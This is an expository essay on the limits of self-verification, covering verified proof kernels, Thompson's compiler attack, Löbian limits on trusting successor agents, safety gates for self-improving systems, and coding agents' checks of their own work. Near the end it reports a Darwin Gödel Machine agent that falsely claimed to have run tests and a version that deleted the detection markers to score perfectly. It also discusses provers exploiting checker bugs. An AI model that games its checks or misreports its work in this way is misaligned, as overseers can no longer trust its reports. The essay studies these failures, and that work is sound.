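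This needs no extra axiom, because Milawa proves only that a statement with a proof of the new kind also has one of the old kind, and Löb's theorem doesn't restrict that. Milawa never proves that its theorems are true, so every checker built on the kernel is only as reliable as the kernel itself. Davis and Magnus Myreen verified the kernel from outside, in HOL4, another relative of HOL Light. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow the logic, and that those lines run correctly on a Lisp system Myreen had verified down to its machine code. HOL is much stronger than Milawa's logic, so they could prove that logic sound without assuming anything new, much as Gentzen proved the consistency of PA from outside PA.

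Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and two colleagues presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, a language whose developers have proved its compiler correct. They proved that every theorem Candle's machine code exports is valid in HOL, and their proof covers the rules for definitions that Harrison left out. They too worked in HOL4, but this time they were checking a logic from within that same logic. Gödel's theorem therefore applied again, and their proof assumes that there is a universe of sets rich enough to interpret HOL.

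Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) also wanted to be able to move, within HOL, between statements about a model of HOL and the corresponding statements in HOL itself. For this they had to assume a type so large that it corresponds to a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a size of infinity that standard set theory cannot prove to exist.

Coq's kernel is larger, and its developers had a more pressing reason to verify it. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2019 that people had found about one critical bug in it per year. They wrote a new checker for most of Coq's logic, in Coq, and proved that it accepts only what the rules allow. The proof assumes that computations in Coq's logic always finish. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Coq cannot prove the assumption. Sozeau's group described the result as a move from trusting code to trusting a theory. The theory is easier to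 trust because it fills only a few pages and has not changed for years, while people keep modifying the code.

Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that Sozeau's group also assumed that Coq's check for whether a recursive definition is safe works, although bugs in that check had made Coq unsound in the past.

Lean's official proof checker, its kernel, is written in C++. Carneiro wrote a second checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. It checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. Carneiro finished the checker first and left most of the proof for later, so when he described Lean4Lean, he had proved only some of the properties he needed.

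Termination was again a problem. Carneiro thought that Gödel's theorem would probably prevent Lean from proving that his checker always finishes. In Lean's case the claim is false anyway, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand had found a way to make such computations run forever. Carneiro's checker therefore stops with an error message if its calls to itself are nested more than 1,000 deep. This is bounded verification, and the limit matters little in practice because no proof in Mathlib exceeds it.

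A second checker is useful even before anyone has verified it. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, but the rewrite for Lean 4 introduced some. Carneiro concludes that developers need independent checkers and formal proofs because good intentions don't prevent mistakes. His own checker, Lean4Lean, follows the C++ kernel so closely that most of the bugs he found in one were also in the other. This similarity would make an eventual proof about Lean4Lean better evidence about the C++ kernel, but it makes agreement between the two weaker evidence that both are right.

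### What still has to be trusted

Even if somebody finished all these proofs, anyone who relied on a theorem from such a system would still be trusting several things, which make up the system's trusted base.

- *The logic.* Each self-verification either assumes something stronger than the logic or says nothing about its consistency.
- *The specification.* A checker establishes the formal statement it receives. If a definition in that statement is wrong, the proof is a correct proof of something else. Verified kernels have specifications too, since somebody had to write down what "sound" means.
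- *The compiler.* People read and verify source code, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it.
- *The hardware.* A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and a processor can have a design fault.

Checking a proof again on another computer protects against errors caused by stray particles, because the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice. But if both computers have the same chip, a fault in its design can produce the same error on both. Intel's early Pentium processors, for example, all gave the same slightly wrong answers to certain divisions.

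Compilers are a harder problem because they are usually written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, pointed out in a lecture published in 1984 that this allows faults in a compiler to stay hidden. Someone could alter a compiler so that it adds a flaw to a certain program, and also adds the alteration itself whenever it compiles a clean copy of the compiler. The alteration then remains in the machine code after it is deleted from the source. Neither reading the source nor recompiling it with the same compiler reveals the alteration. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they didn't create entirely themselves.

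In 2005 David Wheeler published a test for such a compiler, even though the problem looks like the regress of verifiers at its worst, since the compiler corrupts every attempt to replace it. The test checks the suspect compiler, A, using a second, unrelated compiler, B.

1. Compile A's source code with B. The result is a compiler that should behave exactly as A's source prescribes, though its machine code will look different from A's because B translates differently.
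2. Use this new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A was made by compiling its untampered source with a compiler built from that same source, the two files should be identical. This requires that compiling the same source twice gives the same output, which engineers can usually arrange. If A contains something that isn't in its source, the files will differ unless B inserts the same thing. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler used the test on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with one of Intel's compilers as B.

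In Wheeler's test, compiler B can have bugs, or even a hidden alteration of its own, as long as it doesn't reproduce the one in A. The test gives a more definite answer than most checks of this kind because the comparison is exact. But it shows only that A matches its source code, so it won't catch a fault in the source, even an obvious one.

CakeML's developers avoided the problem differently, by running their compiler on its own source inside HOL4 as a series of logical steps, so that no ordinary compiler produced the result. But HOL4 itself depends on an ordinary compiler. Harrison admits he has no fully satisfactory answer for a sceptic who doubts the language, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware all at once.

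### Davis's claim and the Kepler conjecture

Philip Davis claimed in 1972 that people and machines make errors in verification at rates of the same order. If he was right, all this effort shouldn't matter much.

Yampolskiy, who quotes Davis with approval, cites an estimate that at least a third of all mathematical publications contain errors, and he puts the rate of software bugs at 2.3 to 50 per thousand lines. At that rate, a new kernel of 400 lines would have roughly 1 to 20 bugs. One could read this as support for Davis.

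But a bug in a checker seldom spoils a real theorem, because an ordinary proof that goes wrong usually does so in ways that have nothing to do with the bug. Most kernel bugs come to light when somebody examines the code or constructs a strange example. Harrison knew of at least one case in which someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem and then traced the "solution" to a bug. He nevertheless says in the slides for his 2006 talk that even the flakiest theorem provers are far more reliable than most proofs people check by hand. Nobody has measured both error rates on the same set of proofs. Still, a third of publications is a great many, and known cases of a kernel bug behind a published result are very rare. Davis's remark is almost certainly false today as a claim about checking whether steps follow from one another, though proof checkers of this kind barely existed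 when he made it.

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted to the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof of some 300 pages that also relied on a large amount of computer calculation. Pesce (2026) recounts in *Limits of Truth* that twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were "99 per cent certain" it was correct. They had found no mistakes but could not check all the calculations.

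Hales was not content with this and started a project to produce a formal proof, which he and more than twenty collaborators finished in August 2014. They did most of the work in HOL Light, whose kernel Harrison had partly verified, and one part in Isabelle. Checking the proof's many inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original proof, none of which required giving up the theorem.

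The referees were therefore right about the conjecture, although the text they read contained mistakes. We can't determine from one success whether 99% was the correct figure. If it was, one in a hundred proofs that referees accept with the same confidence should turn out to be wrong, and nothing suggests that completed formal proofs fail that often. Formalising the proof gave more assurance than refereeing it, but took longer.

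A version of Davis's claim survives. Harrison expects mistakes in the specification to be more likely than bugs in the prover, and people write specifications. Once the steps are almost certain to be correct, most of the remaining error is human, and a better kernel won't reduce it. But a person has much less to get right. To rely on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a mathematician has to read the statement and a few definitions, such as those of a packing and its density, instead of the 300 pages. She also has to trust that the parts from HOL Light and Isabelle fit together.

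### Checking the work of a stronger mind

A kernel of a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code checks a proof in the same way whoever produced it. Pesce, a writer and lecturer at the University of Sydney, infers that verification works across any difference in ability. He argues that what he calls discernment does not. Discernment includes understanding what a proof has established, judging whether the premises hold, and knowing whether the result was worth wanting. An AI system could write a specification, formalise it and prove that its work meets it, but the person who approves that work might no longer be able to tell whether it is what she meant.

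The first half of this matters most for the claim of equal limits. It means the checker doesn't have to become more intelligent as the prover does, so the premise Augmentation, even if true, doesn't make verification harder for those who stay behind.

A prover can outsmart a checker by exploiting bugs like those found in Isabelle, Coq and Lean 4, so Pesce overstates it when he says that a checker "cannot be outsmarted" because it has no mind. The argument that kernel bugs rarely affect real theorems depends on provers finding them only by accident. A strong prover that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug that no mathematician would have come across. Independent second checkers and proofs about kernels are therefore more useful for checking such a prover's work than they were for checking Hales's.

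Discernment also seems to depend more on the statement than on who proved it. Anyone can understand the Kepler conjecture, and a superhuman proof of it would be no harder to appreciate than Hales's. The difficulty Pesce describes arises when the statements become obscure.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. The ten results OpenAI had published on 1 August all came with formal proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

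Readers checking the main results without a Lean proof are in the position of Hales's referees, but with hundreds of papers. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who noticed the problem. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

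A kernel catches mistakes like sign errors because the next step won't follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries mainly about those manuscripts that Lean has not checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

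When a theorem has a Lean proof, readers don't have to worry about the steps, but they still have to ask what the theorem says and whether it matters. This is Pesce's discernment, and it has proved slow but possible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Others did less well, including a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

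Checking a Lean proof also doesn't verify the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel has checked one, and mathematicians still have to check the other by reading it.

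## An agent that must decide whether to trust its improved successor

The kernel of a proof checker stays the same while people use it, but an AI system that improves itself may replace the program that did its checking. It therefore has to decide in advance whether to trust its successor. If the successor is more capable, it will take actions the original could not have thought of. The original therefore cannot approve those actions one at a time, and needs a general reason to trust whatever the successor decides.

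### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They considered an agent, M₁, that has a goal G and reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and some facts about the world. M₁ takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action achieves G. Suppose M₁ can build a faster agent, M₂, that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. M₂ seems no less trustworthy than M₁, so M₁ ought to be able to approve it.

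1. M₁ may build M₂ only if T proves that building M₂ achieves G.
2. M₁ can read M₂'s code. So T proves that if M₂ takes an action *b*, then "*b* achieves G" is provable in T.
3. To get from there to G, M₁ needs a reflection principle for every action *b* open to M₂: if "*b* achieves G" is provable in T, then *b* achieves G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given *b* only if T already proves that *b* achieves G.

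M₁ would therefore have to prove that every action open to M₂ achieves G, including the bad ones. It can't do that if T is sound, so it can't approve M₂ this way.

Weaver describes a milder case, in which M₂ is only an assistant that proves theorems and reports them. M₁ knows that the assistant reasons in T and makes no mistakes. But when the assistant reports that it has proved A, M₁ can conclude only that A is provable. To accept A itself, M₁ has to check every line of the proof, although it already knows that every line will pass.

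One way out is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let R₀ be PA, and let R₁ be R₀ plus the reflection principle "if A is provable in R₀, then A" for every sentence A. R₂ adds the same principle for R₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in R₁ can approve a successor that reasons in R₀, because R₁ has the principle needed in step 3 as an axiom. That successor cannot approve another agent that reasons in R₀. An agent that starts with R₁₀ can therefore have a line of ten successors, each with a weaker theory than the last. The first agent can prove that R₉ is consistent, but its successor cannot. The agents move down a progression similar to Turing's, which gained theorems at every step.

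This limit matters little in practice, even for an agent that is supposed to improve itself indefinitely. A designer could start with a subscript of 10¹⁰⁰, which takes little more room to write than 10, and no series of upgrades would ever use up that many steps. Every agent in the line could still prove everything that PA proves. The first agent would have to accept an enormous number of reflection principles without checking them, but anyone who accepts PA because its theorems are true has the same reason to accept each of these principles. However, no agent in the line could approve a successor as strong as itself.

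### Permission to act on "assertible"

Weaver keeps a single theory for all the agents and changes the condition for acting. He adds to PA a predicate "is assertible", meant to apply to sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse, because a general rule for the reverse step would assume that every proof is sound, including proofs that use the rule. He also doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not. Adding either the reverse rule or this assumption would make the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" cause problems like those in the liar paradox.

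The system also has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible. It can then show that each line of any proof is assertible. It therefore proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system never proves that its theorems are true.

The agent also needs a rule that connects assertibility to action. Weaver's rule is that whenever a sentence A permits some action, "A is assertible" permits it too. With this rule, an agent that learns its assistant has proved A can act without seeing the proof. It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent could not do because it couldn't tell which half was true.

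The agent still never concludes that A is true. It acts because a designer who trusted the system gave it permission. The designer needs some other reason for that trust, because the system would prove its own theorems assertible even if it were unreliable, just as Roxanne's fuel gauge would agree with itself even if it were broken. Weaver proves that if the starting arithmetic is true, the system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. But if one starts with PA plus the false statement that PA is inconsistent, the extended system still proves that all its theorems are assertible, and it also proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. It follows that every sentence is assertible, so the agent has permission to take any action that some sentence would permit.

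Weaver's rule lets M₁ rely on a particular theorem that M₂ has proved, but it doesn't let M₁ hand over the power to act, because that would require M₁ to endorse all of M₂'s future decisions in advance. He suggests letting M₂ only think and leaving all action to M₁. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean protecting part of its code from rewriting.

His other solution lowers the standard of proof. M₁ needs to prove only the statement "my action achieves G" with "it is assertible that" placed in front of it κ₁ times. M₂ is allowed κ₂ repetitions, one fewer than M₁, and M₃ is allowed one fewer than M₂. Each standard is slightly stricter than the one before, so M₁ can approve M₂. If the κs were ordinary natural numbers, they would eventually reach zero, but the axioms are only that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. Any finite set of these axioms is consistent, so the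 whole set is too, although it holds only in structures with nonstandard elements.

Every agent in this sequence has the same theory, so the theories don't get weaker, but nobody can say how many layers of "assertible" stand between the proof and the goal. Weaver himself calls the system nonstandard, and he assumes that his earlier theorems carry over to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found two ways to stop the loss of strength, which Weaver thinks are similar. He doubts that there is a standard solution without a fundamental change to the problem.

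### The Gödel machine

Ten years earlier, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a self-improving agent that acts on proofs. One part of the machine's initial program deals with its environment, and another searches for proofs. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves that making the change now would yield higher expected utility than continuing to search for a different one.

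This condition accounts for everything the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that each rewrite is globally optimal, at least as far as the axioms and the utility function are right, so the machine cannot get stuck with a change that looks good only in the short term. He also accepts that, because of Gödel's theorem, even a machine with unlimited time has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

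The successor problem returns if the rewritten machine will also act on proofs. Its performance then depends on whether those future proofs lead to good actions, and Löb's theorem limits what the present machine can prove about that. Some rewrites avoid this difficulty because the successor does what the original would have done, only sooner. If a new sorting routine gives the same output as the old one in half the time, the machine can prove this without assuming that its future theorems are true. Milawa replaced its proof checkers in a similar way, by proving that each new one accepted only what the old one could have accepted.

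That could be a large improvement, and Löb's theorem doesn't limit how much faster the successor may be. In practice, the proofs are hard to find. For most changes to a complicated program, nobody knows how to prove that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in the real world, and nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself at useful tasks.

### Trusting one's future probabilities

An agent might settle for high probability instead of proof. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a program can trust its own future judgement in this weaker sense. Each day the program assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, while a slow background process proves the theorems of a theory such as PA one by one. A sentence's probability is like the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true.

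The program must set prices so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If an easily computed pattern identified true sentences and the program kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could keep buying them at a profit, so the program must eventually learn the pattern. Garrabrant and his colleagues constructed such a program. It simulates more and more traders and chooses prices at which their combined trades cannot gain much.

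Such a program comes to assign high probability to its theory's consistency for proofs up to any length it can compute. For example, on day *n* it can estimate the probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most 2ⁿ symbols. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as *n* grows. The probability it assigns to Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, stays below 1.

The program also relies on its later probabilities. Roughly, its current probability for a sentence is at least 90% on the assumption that its probability for that sentence on some future day will be above 90%. Löb's theorem doesn't turn this into a contradiction, because the program has only approximate information about its own probabilities. If a sentence amounts to "my probability for this sentence is below 50%", the program's probabilities for it settle very near 50%, and the program can't reliably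 determine which side of 50% they are on.

This program provides neither certainty nor a guarantee about any particular day. All these results concern the long run, so the program may be badly wrong for a long time first, and an agent might make a single irreversible decision to hand over control during that time. The program is also far too slow to use. And it trusts its own later beliefs, whereas an agent that rewrites itself has to judge the actions of a different program.

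In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to combine probability and action. They say an agent's properties "tile" if the agent keeps them over time. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents' properties tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation.

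### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Gumbau Mezquita argues that an outsider who doesn't rely on the agent's theory can't reliably approve its successor either, because no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself.

He represents each version of the system by the function that its program computes, and a safety property P by a set of such functions. A fixed computable rule turns each program into the next. His theorem requires three things of this rule:

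- A program that never outputs anything lacks P, and it still lacks P after the modification.
- Some program has P and loses it after the modification.
- The new version's function depends only on the old version's function, however somebody wrote the old program.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves the program's status with respect to P. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether the status is preserved depends only on the program's behaviour, and some programs keep their status while others don't.

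Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify a system as permanently safe only if every later version of it computes the same function. He calls such a system narrow rather than general, so he takes the result to mean that nobody can certify a general, self-modifying AI system as permanently safe.

This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let P be the property of being total, which means giving an output for every input. Let the modification turn a function *g* into one that returns *g*(0) + 1 on every input *w* for which *g*(*w*) = *g*(0), and returns nothing on any other input. A program can carry out this modification, and the result depends only on *g*.

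The theorem's other conditions also hold. A function that is undefined everywhere remains so after the modification. The function that returns its own input is total, but its modified version returns 1 on input 0 and nothing on any other input. So the theorem applies, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification preserves that program's status.

If the starting function always returns 0, the next version always returns 1, the one after that always returns 2, and so on. The system never stops changing, but a one-line argument proves what every version will return, because if one version returns *c* on every input, the next returns *c* + 1 on every input. A proof checker could verify this quickly.

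Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns every program, but an engineer needs a proof only about the versions that one system will go through. Certifying each step of that system's path would decide the question only for the programs on the path, not for programs in general, as Gumbau Mezquita argues.

He also claims that no algorithm can predict whether P will survive even when we know that the present version has P. His own illustration is a counterexample. P is again totality, and the modification keeps only a function's output on input 0, so the modified function is never total. An algorithm that always answers "P will not survive" is therefore right about every total function. The general question is undecidable in this example because no algorithm can decide whether the present version is total.

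The second claim does hold for some modifications. In the example with the constant functions, a total function stays total only if it always returns the same value, and no algorithm can decide this for every total function. This version of the result, however, concerns arbitrary systems.

The example isn't narrow by Gumbau Mezquita's definition, because he calls a system narrow when it no longer changes. Constant functions are not intelligent, though, and he could object that no general system would be so orderly. Engineers can use the same idea in more interesting systems. If a fixed filter blocks every forbidden command, and the system can rewrite everything except the filter, then one proof about the filter covers all later versions. He calls this design "shielding" and accepts that the theorem need not apply to it, though he says it sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. It does,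 but a system whose filter stays fixed may still change a great deal.

He also raises a more practical problem. If a new version starts work before somebody has finished checking it, nobody knows for a while whether it is safe. The remedy is to make the system wait, which takes time. Waiting doesn't guarantee that the check will succeed, but a version that fails it never runs.

Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors relies on a similar overstatement. Besides assuming that the supervisors modify themselves, he holds that a supervisor less expressive than the system below it must miss some of that system's behaviour. He proves that if a fixed set of tests omits any input, a modification can change the system's output on an omitted input without changing any test result. This is correct and matters to anyone who relies on tests, but a supervisor can also read code and check proofs. It can tell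 what the program "always return 0" returns without running it on every number, and a 400-line kernel can check a much more capable system's proof about all numbers.

### Allowing only designs that someone can check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) argue for choosing the design first. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. But they argue that one can build systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations, so that the way a system is built proves that it is aligned. They also want these systems to be guaranteed to halt.

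Gumbau Mezquita replies that halting only moves the difficulty elsewhere, because checking one finite system is not enough. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. A system that modifies itself might turn into any of countless finite configurations, so Gumbau Mezquita thinks its safety certificate would have to cover them all.

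He is right that guaranteed halting doesn't make safety decidable. Suppose a program, on input *w*, runs another program for *w* steps and gives a forbidden output if the other program has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if the other program never stops, so a general method for deciding its safety would solve the halting problem. The title of Melo's paper is therefore too strong. But the reply doesn't apply to the proposal to build systems from verified parts, because a certificate for such a system needs to cover only the configurations that its construction allows. Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, grants that worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

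How much such a restriction excludes is the subject of Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant submits programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Each verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper considers three requirements separately:

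- *Safety*: the program never performs a forbidden operation.
- *Confidentiality*: what the program publishes is the same whichever of two secrets it holds.
- *Response*: the program eventually answers every request.

For safety, a rulebook can cover all the forbidden programs, because running a program for long enough reveals any violation. But no rulebook can cover all the safe programs and nothing else. For confidentiality and response, neither kind of rulebook can be complete. With confidentiality, two published records that agree so far may differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may have stopped or may only be slow. With response, no finite record shows that a program will answer every future request.

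Pérez-Acle also shows how to find a safe program that a given rulebook does not certify. Much like Panigrahy and Sharan's program G, it misbehaves only if the rulebook certifies it as safe. Its code is only slightly longer than that of the rulebook's verifier, so the program gets longer as the verifier grows. Much shorter programs may also be hard to certify. One that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and misbehaves if it finds one, is safe exactly when the conjecture is true.

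A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, but Panigrahy and Sharan also found that a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the limit itself. Similarly, any checker that is right about the safety of every program using up to *m* bits of memory must itself use about *m* bits or more.

This result about memory is the best support for the idea that a supervisor must be at least as large as what it supervises. But it applies only to checkers that always give a verdict. A gatekeeper that may refuse a program without showing it to be unsafe can be much smaller. Pérez-Acle therefore argues that a gatekeeper needs only a list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases came from adversarial constructions rather than typical programs.

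The same pattern appears when the gate must check for improvement as well as safety. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always finishes can both accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that isn't. Any such gate fails on a program whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision about it. Letting the gate decide partly at random, with a limited chance of error, doesn't help. If each evaluation has a limit and the number of proposals is finite and known in advance, the gate can check them all, but it then guarantees only a good score on the limited evaluation.

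### Statistical gates and proof-based gates

In practice, a gate will often be a statistical test, which makes mistakes at some rate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares such a gate with one that requires proof, over many rounds of self-modification.

At each step the system proposes a change to its own parameters, which the gate accepts or rejects. Scrivens requires the gate's acceptance rates for unsafe changes to have a finite sum over all future steps, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts one. He requires the gate's acceptance rates for safe changes to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

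A statistical gate cannot easily meet both requirements, because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. To keep the total risk finite, the gate must become stricter over time, which also makes it reject more safe changes. If the risk at step *n* falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, Scrivens proves under mild assumptions that the acceptance rates for safe changes also have a finite sum. The system then almost certainly stops improving. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the best statistical gate may satisfy both requirements.

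Scrivens's comparison over a million steps doesn't depend on that distinction. He allows the gate's rates of accepting unsafe changes to add up to 1, or one in a million at each step. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves, with the safe average one standard deviation higher. To accept only one unsafe change in a million, the gate needs a threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average. That is 3.75 above the safe average, and only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high. A proof-based gate never accepts an unsafe change, and he estimates that it would accept about 500,000 safe ones, assuming it can prove half of the safe changes safe.

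The gap depends heavily on how well the scores separate safe changes from unsafe ones. With a separation of three standard deviations, the same formula gives about 40,000 accepted changes. With five, it gives about 600,000, which is more than the proof-based gate accepts. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the separation was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, for which the formula gives fewer than two.

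A gate can improve the separation by running more tests on each change. If the tests' errors are independent, combining a hundred tests that each separate the groups by half a standard deviation gives a separation of five standard deviations. Scrivens leaves this out by treating the separation as fixed. But if all the tests miss the same kind of danger, their errors are correlated and repeating them doesn't help. An agent that learns which tests it faces can make this problem worse.

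For the proof-based gate, Scrivens starts with parameters already known to be safe and measures how far they are from causing a failure. Knowing how quickly behaviour can change as the parameters change then makes it possible to calculate a distance within which every change is safe. The gate accepts changes within that distance and rejects the rest.

He tried this on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, allowing 147,456 numbers to vary. The gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that his estimate of how quickly behaviour can change was right. Without that estimate, he could give the guarantee only for up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. His count treats all accepted changes alike, but half a million small adjustments near the same starting point may add up to little improvement. To go further, the system needs somebody to establish a new safe starting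 point. The statistical gate isn't limited to changes near a safe starting point, but its decisions may be wrong.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system that replaced proof with tests is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues described in 2025. They kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but did not require proof, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial.

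Their system is a coding agent, consisting of a language model and a Python program that gives it tools and instructions. The language model stays the same throughout, and the agent rewrites only the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent that can still edit code has some chance.
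2. The parent examines records of its own failures and proposes a change to its code.
3. The parent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. These improvements also helped when the agents ran on a different language model. Systems without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

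The archive matters because some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them. Schmidhuber's machine could accept a temporary loss only if it proved that the loss would lead to a larger gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine can test the change without a proof, since keeping a poor agent in the archive does little harm and better ones remain available.

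Its tests can also be fooled. In one experiment, the researchers tried to reduce a fault in which the agent claimed to have run tests that it hadn't run. They detected the fault using special markers in the agent's records. One new version removed the code that produced the markers, so it got a perfect score without fixing the fault. The researchers discovered this by reading the agent's code and records. Gumbau Mezquita had to construct a system that passes every test while violating the requirement, but here one arose because the search rewarded high scores.

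A test score also measures the agent itself, whereas self-improvement depends on the agents it produces. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Schmidhuber and several colleagues found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so their system chooses each parent by the results of its existing descendants. It did better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time. Choosing parents this way comes closer to judging the long-run value of a change, which the original Gödel machine was supposed to prove, but it relies on a sample of results rather than a proof.

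Other work has restored some of the proof. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves five rules for accepting changes by checking every reachable state in small models of the system. These models have between 72 and 291 states and leave out the system's learned parts, for which the paper relies on measurements. Its evidence that improvements accumulate comes from one run on real hardware, and it describes the preservation of its guarantees as "empirical, not a proof about all futures". Monitoring reduces the gap between the models and the running code but doesn't close it.

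## A language model that checks its own answers

The Darwin Gödel Machine used programming tests to identify which new versions worked. Where no such tests exist, the language model inside an AI system often has to judge its own work. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People can ask it to assess an answer as easily as they can ask it to write one.

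We can learn little from Gödel's theorem about a system that often makes mistakes and contradicts itself, but we can count the mistakes. Researchers give a model questions whose answers they know, ask it whether its own answers are right, and compare its judgments with the known answers. This lets them measure how much error remains after the model has checked itself.

### Coding agents in 2026

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten coding agents that solve tasks by typing commands. They ran the official grader on an agent's first complete solution and compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

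The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. Only about 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

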